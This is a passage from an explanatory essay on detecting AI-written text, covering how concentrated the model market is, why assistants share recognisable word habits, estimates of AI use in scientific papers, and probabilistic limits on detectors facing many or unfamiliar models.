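Price matters most to people who generate text in bulk. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones. In late 2024, a 500-token answer cost half a cent. At that price, switching to a model 5.6 times cheaper would save a student 0.4 cents on a short essay and save a spammer about $41,000 on ten million messages of the same length.

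The analysis found no clear change in this price ratio since 2023, so relative prices are unlikely to explain why open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Improvements in the models' quality are a more plausible cause. According to MIT Sloan's summary, Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at release and then quickly narrow the gap. NeuronFeed reports that by mid-2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, scored 57 on one broad index of ability, against 61 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.

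Customers still pay more for some tasks. 陈 (2026) reports in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of OpenRouter users' spending on programming in November 2026, more than twice the share of the runner-up, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the gap in ability between closed and open models widened again, more of this demanding work would probably return to closed models. Ordinary prose might not, because many models already write it well enough.

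Benchmark scores do not predict a model's popularity very well. The Stochastic Parrot's *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026) found no relationship between benchmark scores and usage among 26 models on OpenRouter. The analysis included only models already among the platform's fifty most popular, which would hide much of any real relationship. Still, the most-used model scored below the middle of the group.

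For most people, the convenience of a built-in or familiar assistant probably matters more than price or small differences in quality. Habit appears to be getting stronger for at least one chatbot. Rijo reports that the share of new Claude users who were still active after six months rose from 25% to 45%. If Google or Microsoft replaced the model behind a writing tool, the market could also shift quickly, because millions of people would change source model without choosing to.

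Many models are already small enough to run on a phone or laptop, which could weaken the link between text and providers. The median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and compressed versions of small Llama and Qwen models were among the ten most downloaded recent releases. Aubakirova and colleagues warn that OpenRouter's data does not cover local use, so small models may be gaining users even as their share on the platform falls. Local use could still be concentrated in a few models. If a phone maker installed the same model on hundreds of millions of devices, detector makers would have only one more model to account for, even though no provider would have a record of the text.

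## Why texts from the main models resemble each other

Premise 3 is that the most-used models write in recognisable ways. This could mean that each model has its own habits, that assistants from different providers share habits, or that all machine text differs from human text. If all machine text differed from human text in the same way, the number of models would hardly matter for detection. The evidence is strong for individual habits and good for shared ones, but text from base models counts against a universal machine style.

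### Each model's own habits

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell which of five models had written a text. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o (then a model behind ChatGPT), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained the classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

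To find out what gave the models away, they altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
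| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

The models can be told apart mostly by their word choice, since scrambling the word order barely reduced accuracy. The first word of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "and" less often than the others. But the models could still be told apart after their answers were translated into Chinese, which removes the English phrases, so they must also differ in content. ChatGPT tended to explain at length, while Claude kept to the main points.

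Despite these results, paraphrasing may still weaken a detector. The classifier for paraphrased answers was trained on such answers, whereas a detector in everyday use may have been trained only on originals. The task was also easier than real detection, because the classifier chose among five known models and the data included no human writing.

The differences were much smaller within a model family. Sun and colleagues could identify which of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had written a text only 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Changing the sampling method made almost no recognisable difference. A provider that offers several sizes of one model therefore adds less variety than the same number of unrelated models would.

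### Habits that assistants share

Each model can have its own habits and still resemble the others. In another test, Sun and colleagues added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five assistants. They trained a classifier on five of the six models and checked which of those five it attributed the sixth model's answers to. When Grok was left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its answers to ChatGPT, and it tended to do the same with Claude's and Gemini's. The classifier had to choose one of the five, so this shows that ChatGPT was the closest match, but not how close.

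*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this resemblance by collecting 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. A separate program, an *embedding model*, turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its content. The similarity score for two lists is close to 1 if the answers are nearly the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Among the 25 models examined in detail, answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers also shared wording. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

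Jiang and colleagues found that answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, the main threshold for similarity. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, which suggests that the models' answers do resemble each other, but less than the raw scores imply.

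One of Jiang and colleagues' measurements is more useful for counting sources. They pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a request and picked the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight different models. The number would be one if each model's answers formed a separate group, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is not close to either, though nobody knows what the number would be for 25 human authors.

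*Machine individuality* (2026), a study of how models judge words, found that agreement between models accounted for 32.1% of the variation in their ratings, more than any other source. Each model also departed from the consensus in its own consistent way.

Resemblance between models helps detection only where their texts also differ from what people write. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 90% of the metaphors for time compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so it would be of little use to a detector. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

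In The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away*, Spero says that 100 arguments from a language model will cluster in a narrow band, whereas human arguments are very diverse. That is plausible, but the clustering may depend on how people prompt the model. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors with prompts that discouraged obvious answers, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%.

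Better evidence comes from a study of grammar that compares models directly with human authors. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, academic papers, blogs and film scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of each text and asked it to write 500 more in the same style. They then compared the result with the author's own next 500 words by counting 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each in base and post-trained versions.

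All four post-trained models shared a dense style with many nouns. They used present participial clauses, as in "dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows", at two to five times the human rate. They also used one and a half to two times as many *nominalisations*, which are nouns made from other words, such as "development", as humans did. The gap was even wider for certain words. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human authors did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts.

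The models differed in some ways. Both versions of GPT-4o used words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, while every version of Llama used them less often than people did. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones, which is some evidence that greater ability alone does not remove the difference.

### Where the shared style comes from

Reinhart and colleagues' comparison suggests that post-training is the main cause. The base versions of Llama 3 used most of the features at rates close to those of human writers, and their vocabulary was also closer to that of human writers than the post-trained versions' was. A base model and its post-trained version share the same pretraining, so the difference between them must have arisen afterwards. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison for GPT-4o, because its base model is not public.

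Companies post-train their assistants for similar purposes. They want answers that are helpful, polite and well organised, and they often ask people to rate answers so that training can favour the better ones. Even a modest preference among raters can have a large effect. In the standard form of this training, the program tries to raise the model's score while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. If answers containing a certain word score higher by r, and β is the strength of the penalty, then the ideal solution multiplies the odds of using that word by

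e^(r/β)

Suppose a model initially uses "delve" in one answer out of 1,000, and r/β is 3. The odds then rise about twentyfold, so the word appears in about 2% of answers. Raters at different companies who like the same sort of polished prose could push unrelated models in the same direction.

It is less certain whether raters' preferences explain the overuse of any particular word. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) lists them as one of several possible causes, along with the choice of training algorithm and an association between certain words and scientific writing. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) treats human feedback as a likely cause, but notes that conclusive evidence is missing.

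A second possible cause is that models train on the same web data, such as the public collection Common Crawl. Spero gave McKenzie this as one reason Pangram can recognise new open models. Shared data may well lead models to the same facts and ideas. It explains the typical assistant style less well, because Llama's base models learned from web text and still wrote much more like people.

Spero's other explanation, that new models learn from text written by ChatGPT or Claude, has experimental support. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. For the companies' own post-trained versions of models from these two families, accuracy was 99.9%. Sun and colleagues also trained two copies of one Qwen base model,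 one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier distinguished the copies 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, the models' style depended more on the text used for fine-tuning than on the base model.

A provider that distils ChatGPT adds a model to the market but little stylistic variety. Models can also pick up each other's style by accident, since the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. Jiang and colleagues considered this a possible reason for the similarities they found, but they could not check because companies keep their training data secret.

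### Text from base models

The signal that detectors rely on comes mainly from how companies train assistants, not from machine authorship as such. Detectors tend to classify text from base models, which haven't had this training, as human. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models by having them continue the same human-written openings. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the texts from post-trained models and 9.2% of those from base models.

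Base-model text can still be distinguished from human text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector whose training data included base-model text. It classified such text with 97.33% accuracy, slightly below its results for post-trained models. Base models seem to leave statistical traces, but a detector trained only on assistants' prose can miss them.

The result fits Goedecke's view that nothing intrinsic separates machine prose from human prose, at least for today's commercial detectors. Most people will keep using assistants because it is hard to get a base model to write a requested essay. But anyone who post-trains a base model differently might get a fluent assistant without the familiar style.

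### Counting words in scientific papers

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, words such as "delve" suddenly became common in scientific papers. Researchers have used this surge to estimate how many papers involve AI, without classifying individual papers. Their methods work because many authors used models that overuse the same words.

The reasoning fits in one equation. Let f be the share of papers that contain a certain word, h the share that would contain it if people wrote everything, and a the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it. If α is the share of papers written with AI, then

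f = (1 − α)h + αa, and so α = (f − h)/(a − h)

Researchers can count f, and they can estimate h from the years before ChatGPT. Estimating a is difficult because nobody knows which published papers involved AI.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided the problem by estimating only a minimum for α, the share of abstracts written with a language model's help. They counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts and extended a straight line through each word's 2021 and 2022 frequencies to get h, its expected frequency in 2024. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. For frequent words, the gap between the observed frequency f and h is more informative. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. Since a − h cannot exceed 1, where a is the word's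 frequency in abstracts written with a model's help, α must be at least 5.2%. Two separate groups of words, 291 rare and ten common, gave minimums of 13.6% and 13.4%.

Scientific vocabulary also changes for reasons other than language models, but the words affected are different. In 2021, nearly all the words used more often than expected were about the pandemic, whereas in 2024 they were mostly verbs and adjectives that would fit a paper on any subject.

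Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, instead estimated α from examples. They generated AI versions of scientific text, counted the words in these and in papers from before ChatGPT, and searched for the mixture of the two that best matched each month's new papers. Their α is a share of sentences, not of papers. For example, if a word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 3% of sentences in new papers, the estimate of α from that word alone is (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 20%. In tests on mixtures with a known share of AI text, their estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points.

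A newer method, used in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), doesn't need the examples. It uses groups of words large enough that almost every AI-assisted text should contain at least one of them. That makes a close to 1, so (f − h)/(1 − h) is close to α. With a single word, the formula gives only a minimum for α. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 against an expected 33%, so α was at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

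| Study | Texts | Value of a | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Unknown | At least 13.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | Estimated from AI samples | 22.5% of sentences |
| Liang and colleagues | Mathematics abstracts, September 2024 | Estimated from AI samples | 7.7% of sentences |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Assumed close to 1 | 31% |
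| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers, December 2025 | Assumed close to 1 | 89% |

The 89% figure includes any paper in which AI helped with some part of the text, even if it only polished the English. It also assumes that human vocabulary would have continued its earlier trend. People may have picked up some of these words from AI text, which would make the estimate too high. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is small, citing a mid-2025 survey in which more than 70% of researchers said they used AI for help with writing.

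### Why the method needs a few dominant models

An invented example can show how a more varied market would differ. Suppose that 20% of abstracts involve AI, that people use "delve" in 0.1% of the abstracts they write without it, and that one dominant model uses the word in 10%. Then f, the share of all abstracts containing "delve", is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.08%. The word has become about 21 times as common, which is easy to notice.

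Now suppose that authors use AI just as much but divide their work equally among 100 models, each of which overuses a different word. Only 0.2% of abstracts come from the model that overuses "delve", so f is 0.998 × 0.1% + 0.002 × 10%, or about 0.12%. The word is only 1.2 times as common as before, a rise that could easily be a passing fashion.

Pooling the 100 favourite words would recover some of the signal, but researchers would first have to find them among thousands of words with similar small increases. Human-written papers are also more likely to contain words from a larger group by chance. As h approaches 1, the estimate becomes unstable.

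Methods that rely on samples have a different problem, since the samples must match the models and prompts that authors actually use. Holzwarth and colleagues note that in two such studies, Liang's group and Geng and Trotta reached estimates of 18% and 35%, respectively, for the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. When only a few models are popular, researchers can at least sample them all and see how much the estimate varies.

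The surge required only that a few vocabularies dominate, so a hundred models that all overused "delve" would have produced the same rise as one. Kobak and colleagues cannot separate the influence of different models, so their data do not show how much of the surge came from ChatGPT's popularity and how much from habits it shared with its rivals.

### The decline of "delve"

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that the words best known as signs of AI use began to decline in the abstracts of scientific preprints in April 2024, shortly after researchers had drawn attention to them. "Delve" had peaked between January and March. Authors probably kept using AI but removed the words that might give them away.

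In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) found that some words typical of language models became rarer between 2024 and 2025 while others continued to spread. "Underscore" and its variants had the largest increase, up to 29-fold. Thelwall and Kousha also found words that language models seem to avoid, such as "thus" and "moreover".

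Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) followed the trend further in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, which covers 44 years of papers from CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. The use of words typical of AI rose sharply around 2024 and then declined. The papers' overall vocabulary became more varied, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has made all scientific prose sound alike. However, people edit papers before publication, so published papers are a weaker test of how models write than text taken directly from an assistant.

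Careful authors may not be the only cause of the decline. Newer models may also use these words less, and counts of published papers can't separate the two explanations. Either way, someone who searched only for "delve" would have concluded that AI use was falling after early 2024, while Holzwarth and colleagues' broader estimate for full papers rose from 52% in 2024 to 77% in 2025.

A trained classifier is less fragile than a short word list because it can combine many small differences, including the frequencies of common words such as "the". But even in a very concentrated market, a classifier may have to handle several styles in a year if a provider changes its post-training every few months.

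## How the number of models affects a detector, in theory

Premise 4 is that detection is manageable when a detector has only a few sources to learn. Detection could stop being manageable because many models might have written a text, or because the detector hasn't learned the one that did. Simple probability theory shows that unfamiliar models are a much bigger problem than a large number of models.

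### One known model

Suppose that only one language model exists, and that a detector has its exact probabilities and equally exact probabilities for human writing. Let P(x) be the probability that the model writes the text x, and H(x) the probability that a person does. The detector adds up a score over the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on:

S = Σ ln [P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / H(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

A token raises the score if the model was more likely than a person to choose it, and lowers the score otherwise. The total, S, is called the *log-likelihood ratio* and equals ln [P(x)/H(x)]. The detector flags the text if S reaches a cut-off t. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson proved that no other test catches more AI text at the same false-positive rate. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, applied this framework to models such as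 GPT-2.

Suppose that wherever the word "crucial" would fit, the model uses it 20% of the time and people use it 10% of the time. Each "crucial" then adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, to the score, and any other word in that position adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118. The average change per position is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or about 0.044 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms), on the model's text and −0.037 nats on human text.

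The average gain per token on the model's own text is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between P and H, written KL(P,H). It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The cut-off, t, limits the false-positive rate. A text that scores at least t is at least eᵗ times as likely to come from the model as from a person. The model's probabilities for all such texts add up to at most 1, so the human probabilities, which add up to the false-positive rate, total at most e⁻ᵗ. A cut-off of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, therefore keeps the false-positive rate to at most one in 10,000. If the average gain is 0.05 nats per token, the average AI text reaches that cut-off after 184 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph. The gain of 0.05 is an invented figure used from here on.

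A detector would still miss about half of AI texts of that length, because scores vary. A rough calculation that treats tokens as independent suggests that it would need about 390 tokens to catch 95% of AI texts.

### Many known models

Now suppose that there are k models, all known exactly. Model i has the distribution Pᵢ and writes a share wᵢ of all AI text. The detector doesn't know which model wrote a given text, so it replaces P with a weighted mixture:

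M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … + wₖPₖ(x)

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, also treat AI text as a mixture, and note that most earlier detectors target one particular model. None of the terms is negative, so M(x) is at least wᵢPᵢ(x) for whichever model wrote the text. Taking logarithms gives

ln [M(x)/H(x)] ≥ ln [Pᵢ(x)/H(x)] − ln(1/wᵢ)

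Not knowing the source therefore lowers a text's total score by at most ln(1/wᵢ), however long the text is. As the text goes on, the mixture gives more weight to the models that predicted the earlier tokens well, so it soon behaves much like the true source. The cut-off can stay the same because M is itself a probability distribution, so the argument about false positives still holds.

The average loss over all AI text is at most Σ wᵢ ln(1/wᵢ), the *entropy* of the shares. The table gives this bound for the invented five-provider market from the discussion of concentration, with one model per provider, and for markets with more models, all used equally.

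| Known models | Average loss, at most (nats) | Extra tokens needed | Total tokens for an average AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 184 |
| Five, with shares of 60%, 15%, 10%, 8% and 7% | 1.21 | 24 | 208 |
| 24, equally used | 3.18 | 64 | 248 |
| 1,000, equally used | 6.91 | 138 | 322 |
| 1,000,000, equally used | 13.8 | 276 | 460 |

With a million known models, the detector would need two and a half times as much text as with one. Each doubling of the number of models adds at most 14 tokens. Rare models are slightly harder to detect than popular ones. In the five-provider market, the detector loses at most 0.51 nats on the leader's text and 2.66 nats on the smallest provider's. All these figures are upper limits. The real loss is smaller if the models resemble each other, and zero if they are identical, even if there are a thousand of them.

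Testing for each model separately carries the same penalty. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes a test of whether a particular model wrote a text, where the default assumption is that a person or any other model did. A detector could run such a test for each of a million models and flag the text if any test is positive. But each test could produce a false alarm, so keeping the overall rate at one in 10,000 would require a rate of one in ten billion per test, which would raise each test's cut-off by 13.8 nats.

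Short texts may be hard to detect even if the market had only one model. A 50-token spam reply on Reddit would gain only 2.5 nats on average, far below the cut-off.

### An unfamiliar model

The outlook is worse if the detector has never learned the source model. Suppose that P wrote the text but the detector uses the probabilities of another model, Q, as a stand-in. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) calls this the black-box setting, as opposed to the white-box setting where Q and P are the same. Since ln(Q/H) equals ln(P/H) − ln(P/Q), the average gain per token becomes

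KL(P,H) − KL(P,Q)

The subtracted term measures how badly Q imitates P. Unlike the loss from a mixture, it applies to every token.

| KL(P,Q), in nats per token | Average gain per token | Tokens for an average AI text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 184 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 230 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 460 |
| 0.045 | 0.005 | 1,842 |
| 0.06 | −0.01 | Never reaches the cut-off |

A single unfamiliar model at a distance of 0.03 from the stand-in is therefore as hard to detect as a million equally used models that the detector knows. At a distance of 0.06, detection gets harder as the text gets longer.

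The average gain can be negative even if the unfamiliar model doesn't write like a person. Suppose the stand-in uses "crucial" 20% of the time and people use it 10% of the time, as before, but the unfamiliar model uses it only 5% of the time. The average gain on the unfamiliar model's text is then 0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.118, or −0.077. Human text scores −0.037, so the detector would rate the model's text as more human-like than text written by people.

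Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021), in *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, analysed likelihood-ratio tests that use the wrong distributions. When the distributions are right, the probability of a miss falls exponentially as the amount of data grows. They proved that this exponential fall stops if the average gain under the true source is below the cut-off per observation. Their proof assumes independent observations, and tokens are not independent, but the same problem arises for any text where the average gain settles below zero.

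A detector can use a mixture of known models instead of a single stand-in. By the inequality for mixtures, its score is then at most ln(1/wᵢ) below the score that model i alone would have given. In a long text, the mixture therefore does about as well as the known model closest to the true source. Adding another model lowers the score only slightly at most, and may bring the detector closer to models that it has not learned. Models that differ from each other are more useful to collect, since a near copy of a known model adds almost nothing.

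It also explains why shared habits matter so much. If a new assistant has learned from ChatGPT's answers, some known model is probably close to it, which would make KL(P,Q) small. A base model, or one with unusual post-training, may not be close to any known model.

In *kNNProxy*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better stand-in improves detection. They collected text from private models and stored many short passages with the token that followed each one. To examine a suspect text, their detector looks up similar passages and blends the tokens that followed them into the stand-in's predictions. This makes the stand-in behave more like the private model without access to that model's weights.

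Wong and colleagues measured the results by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a more AI-like score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On text from eight private models, the probability test Binoculars averaged 0.974 with its usual pair of stand-ins and 0.990 with the adjusted version. The largest gain was for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 0.920 to 0.975. They also limited the influence of very improbable tokens, so the better match may not explain the whole improvement. The adjustment requires samples that reflect the source model, so it doesn't solve the problem of a model that nobody has sampled.

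### Combining models in practice

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2024), in *MOSAIC*, built a detector that combines several models. Like Binoculars, it has no separate model of human writing. At each token it works as follows:

1. Each model in the group computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. An algorithm from information theory chooses the weights for mixing these probabilities. It looks for the mixture that would need the fewest bits to encode the next token in the worst case, whichever of the models produced it.
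3. The detector computes how surprising the actual token is under the mixture.
4. It subtracts the surprise it would expect on average if one of the models, the *reference model*, had chosen the token.

A low average over the whole text indicates AI. The reference model is whichever one predicts human writing best, often the largest.

Dubois and colleagues developed the method because the performance of detectors that use a fixed pair of models depends heavily on the pair. They tried Binoculars with various pairs of Falcon models on text from GPT-4. The best pair had an AUROC of 0.969. The worst had an AUROC of 0.293, so it usually ranked AI text as more human than human text.

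One study started with two versions of Llama 2, then added models and measured how much text from each source the detector caught at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Models in the detector | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral (base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama models | 67.4% | 63.6% | 57.7% |
| The two, plus TowerBase-7B | 62.9% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| The two, plus TowerBase-13B | 84.4% | 76.9% | 54.6% |
| All four | 83.1% | 77.1% | 56.8% |

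Nearly all the improvement came from adding one model, TowerBase-13B, which also became the reference model when all four were combined. The smaller TowerBase model added little, probably because it resembled the Llama models already in the group. This agrees with the theory that the variety of the models matters more than their number.

Dubois and colleagues report a result that fits less well. They generated text with models already in their detector, MOSAIC, and expected this text to be easy to detect. The AUROC was 0.965 for Falcon-40B's text and 0.986 for Llama-2-7B's, which is good but no better than usual. They concluded that a generator's size and the quality of its text matter more than whether the generator is in the detector. However, MOSAIC compares language models only with each other, while the likelihood ratio above compares the source model with human writing, so MOSAIC may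 be unable to make full use of a known source.

MOSAIC also requires all its models to divide text into the same tokens, which rules out most combinations of models from different developers. With four Llama-type models, MOSAIC took about an hour to check 1,000 texts on one powerful graphics chip. Running a million models this way would be impractical, even if the mathematics allowed it.

### The cost of learning each model

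A commercial classifier avoids this computation by learning from samples, but someone has to collect them. Gerber and Polyanskiy (2022), in *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing*, studied how many samples a test needs when only examples from the two sources are available. Physicists faced this situation in the search for the Higgs boson. They could not compute the probabilities directly, so they trained a classifier on simulated particle collisions.

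Suppose a detector has n samples from each of two sources and must decide which source produced all m new observations. For several broad families of distributions, Gerber and Polyanskiy found that a reliable test requires the product n × m to exceed a certain value, which rises as the sources become more alike. Within limits, a detector with ten times as much text to judge therefore needs only a tenth of the training samples. But n can't fall below a minimum, however long the suspect text is.

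Their result concerns two sources. With k models that have little in common, the collector would repeat the sampling for each, so the number of samples grows in proportion to k. At half a cent per answer, the 10,000 samples per model that Sun and colleagues used would cost $50 for one model, $1,200 for two dozen and $50 million for a million. These sums leave out the work of finding each model, getting it to run and repeating the sampling after every update. They also overstate the cost for models that resemble each other, since a few samples of one may be enough.

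So the length of text that a detector needs grows with the logarithm of the number of models, while the work of preparing the detector can grow in direct proportion to that number. Premise 4 is right about the collector's work. The number of models matters in practice because a company that can't afford to prepare its detector for every model will leave some out.

### From coverage to missed texts

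The effect of those gaps depends on how much text comes from the missing models. If model i writes a share wᵢ of the AI text and the detector catches a proportion dᵢ of it, then the proportion caught overall, or *recall*, is

recall = Σ wᵢdᵢ

Recall is 1 minus the false-negative rate. Suppose a detector catches 99% of text from models it has learned and 30% of text from other models. If 95% of AI-written text comes from models it has learned, recall is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 30%, or 95.6%. If that share drops to 60%, recall falls to 71.4%.

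If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector would then miss about 29 AI essays instead of 4. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 9 students in both cases, so the share of wrong flags would rise only from 8.6% to 11.2%.

Coverage matters less if the detector works well on unfamiliar models. If it caught 90% of their text instead of 30%, recall at 60% coverage would be 95.4%, almost the same as in the first case. The argument that having few providers makes detection easier therefore depends on both market shares and the gap between the two detection rates, which only tests on new models can measure.

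For the students in the earlier example who try to avoid detection, coverage was only 50%, so the detector with rates of 99% and 30% would catch 64.5% of their AI-written essays.

### Could detection become impossible?

All these calculations assume that AI text differs measurably from human text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how well any detector can perform, based on the *total variation distance* (TV) between AI and human text. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

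A detector with a fixed cut-off amounts to a set of texts that it flags. The proportion of AI texts in that set can exceed the proportion of human texts by at most TV, so the detection rate is at most the false-positive rate plus TV. Averaging this limit over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, even the best possible detector has an AUROC of about 0.6. To catch 90% of AI text with a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89. A watermark can artificially create a distance that large.

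The formula is proven, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with two experiments. In one, larger networks came closer to an artificial language whose probabilities were known exactly. In the other, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text and found that TV fell as the models grew. To make that estimate feasible, they reduced the vocabulary to five groups of tokens. Varshney and colleagues had already shown that when a model has lower perplexity on human text, its output is harder to distinguish from human text.

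Both arguments concern models trained to predict human text, such as base models. Post-training has a different aim, and the larger assistants that Reinhart and colleagues studied were no closer to human style than the smaller ones. So the assumption may be correct for base models but wrong for the assistants that write most AI text.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, objected that the limit is too gloomy if the detector can examine more than one sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. For n independent samples, the total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number needed to reach an AUROC of A is of the order of

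(1/TV²) × ln[1/(1 − A)]

If the distance between the two sources is halved, a detector therefore needs about four times as many samples, but a finite number is enough unless the sources are identical. Samples on related subjects give the detector less information than independent ones, and Chakraborty and colleagues derived a larger sample requirement for that case.

In a test of the claim on real text, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged pairs of passages from the same source instead of single ones. That increase is suspiciously large. If scores follow a bell curve, a second independent passage should raise 73% to only about 81%, so the pairs probably helped the classifier in some other way too. The general trend is more convincing, since several existing detectors also improved with longer text.

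The two papers are consistent. Sadasivan and colleagues' formula also holds for a collection of samples, which has a larger TV than a single sample. How well a detector can work therefore depends on how much text it can get. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* that this amount varies with the application. Someone checking a suspected bot may have thousands of its posts, while a teacher may have only one essay.

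### What the calculations leave out

These calculations assume that the detector has the exact P, but a model's probabilities depend on the prompt, which a detector rarely has. Each way of prompting a model is in effect another source, so a market with five models may contain many more than five styles. For a prompt used to produce one in a million AI texts, the detector would lose up to 13.8 nats of evidence if it had learned that prompt, and could lose much more if it had not.

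The distribution of human writing is even harder to estimate. Zhou and colleagues point out that neither the human nor the model distribution is known, and they trained their detector on human texts from before ChatGPT's release. Even a perfect H would be an average over many different people. Suppose that one person in a million writes exactly as the model does. Then H(x) is at least a millionth of P(x), so no text by the model can score more than 13.8 nats, however long it is. With a cut-off of 9.2 nats, the detector could have an overall false-positive rate of one in 10,000 and still flag nearly every long text that this person wrote.

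Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, replaced the single H with a whole class of possible writers, and required the detector to work for every one of them. They also allowed someone to alter a share ε of the model's tokens. Under their assumptions, they found the exact value of ε at which detection becomes impossible. For each writer, they take the largest ratio between the model's probability for a token and the writer's. If R is the smallest such ratio among all the writers, detection is impossible once

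ε ≥ 1 − 1/R

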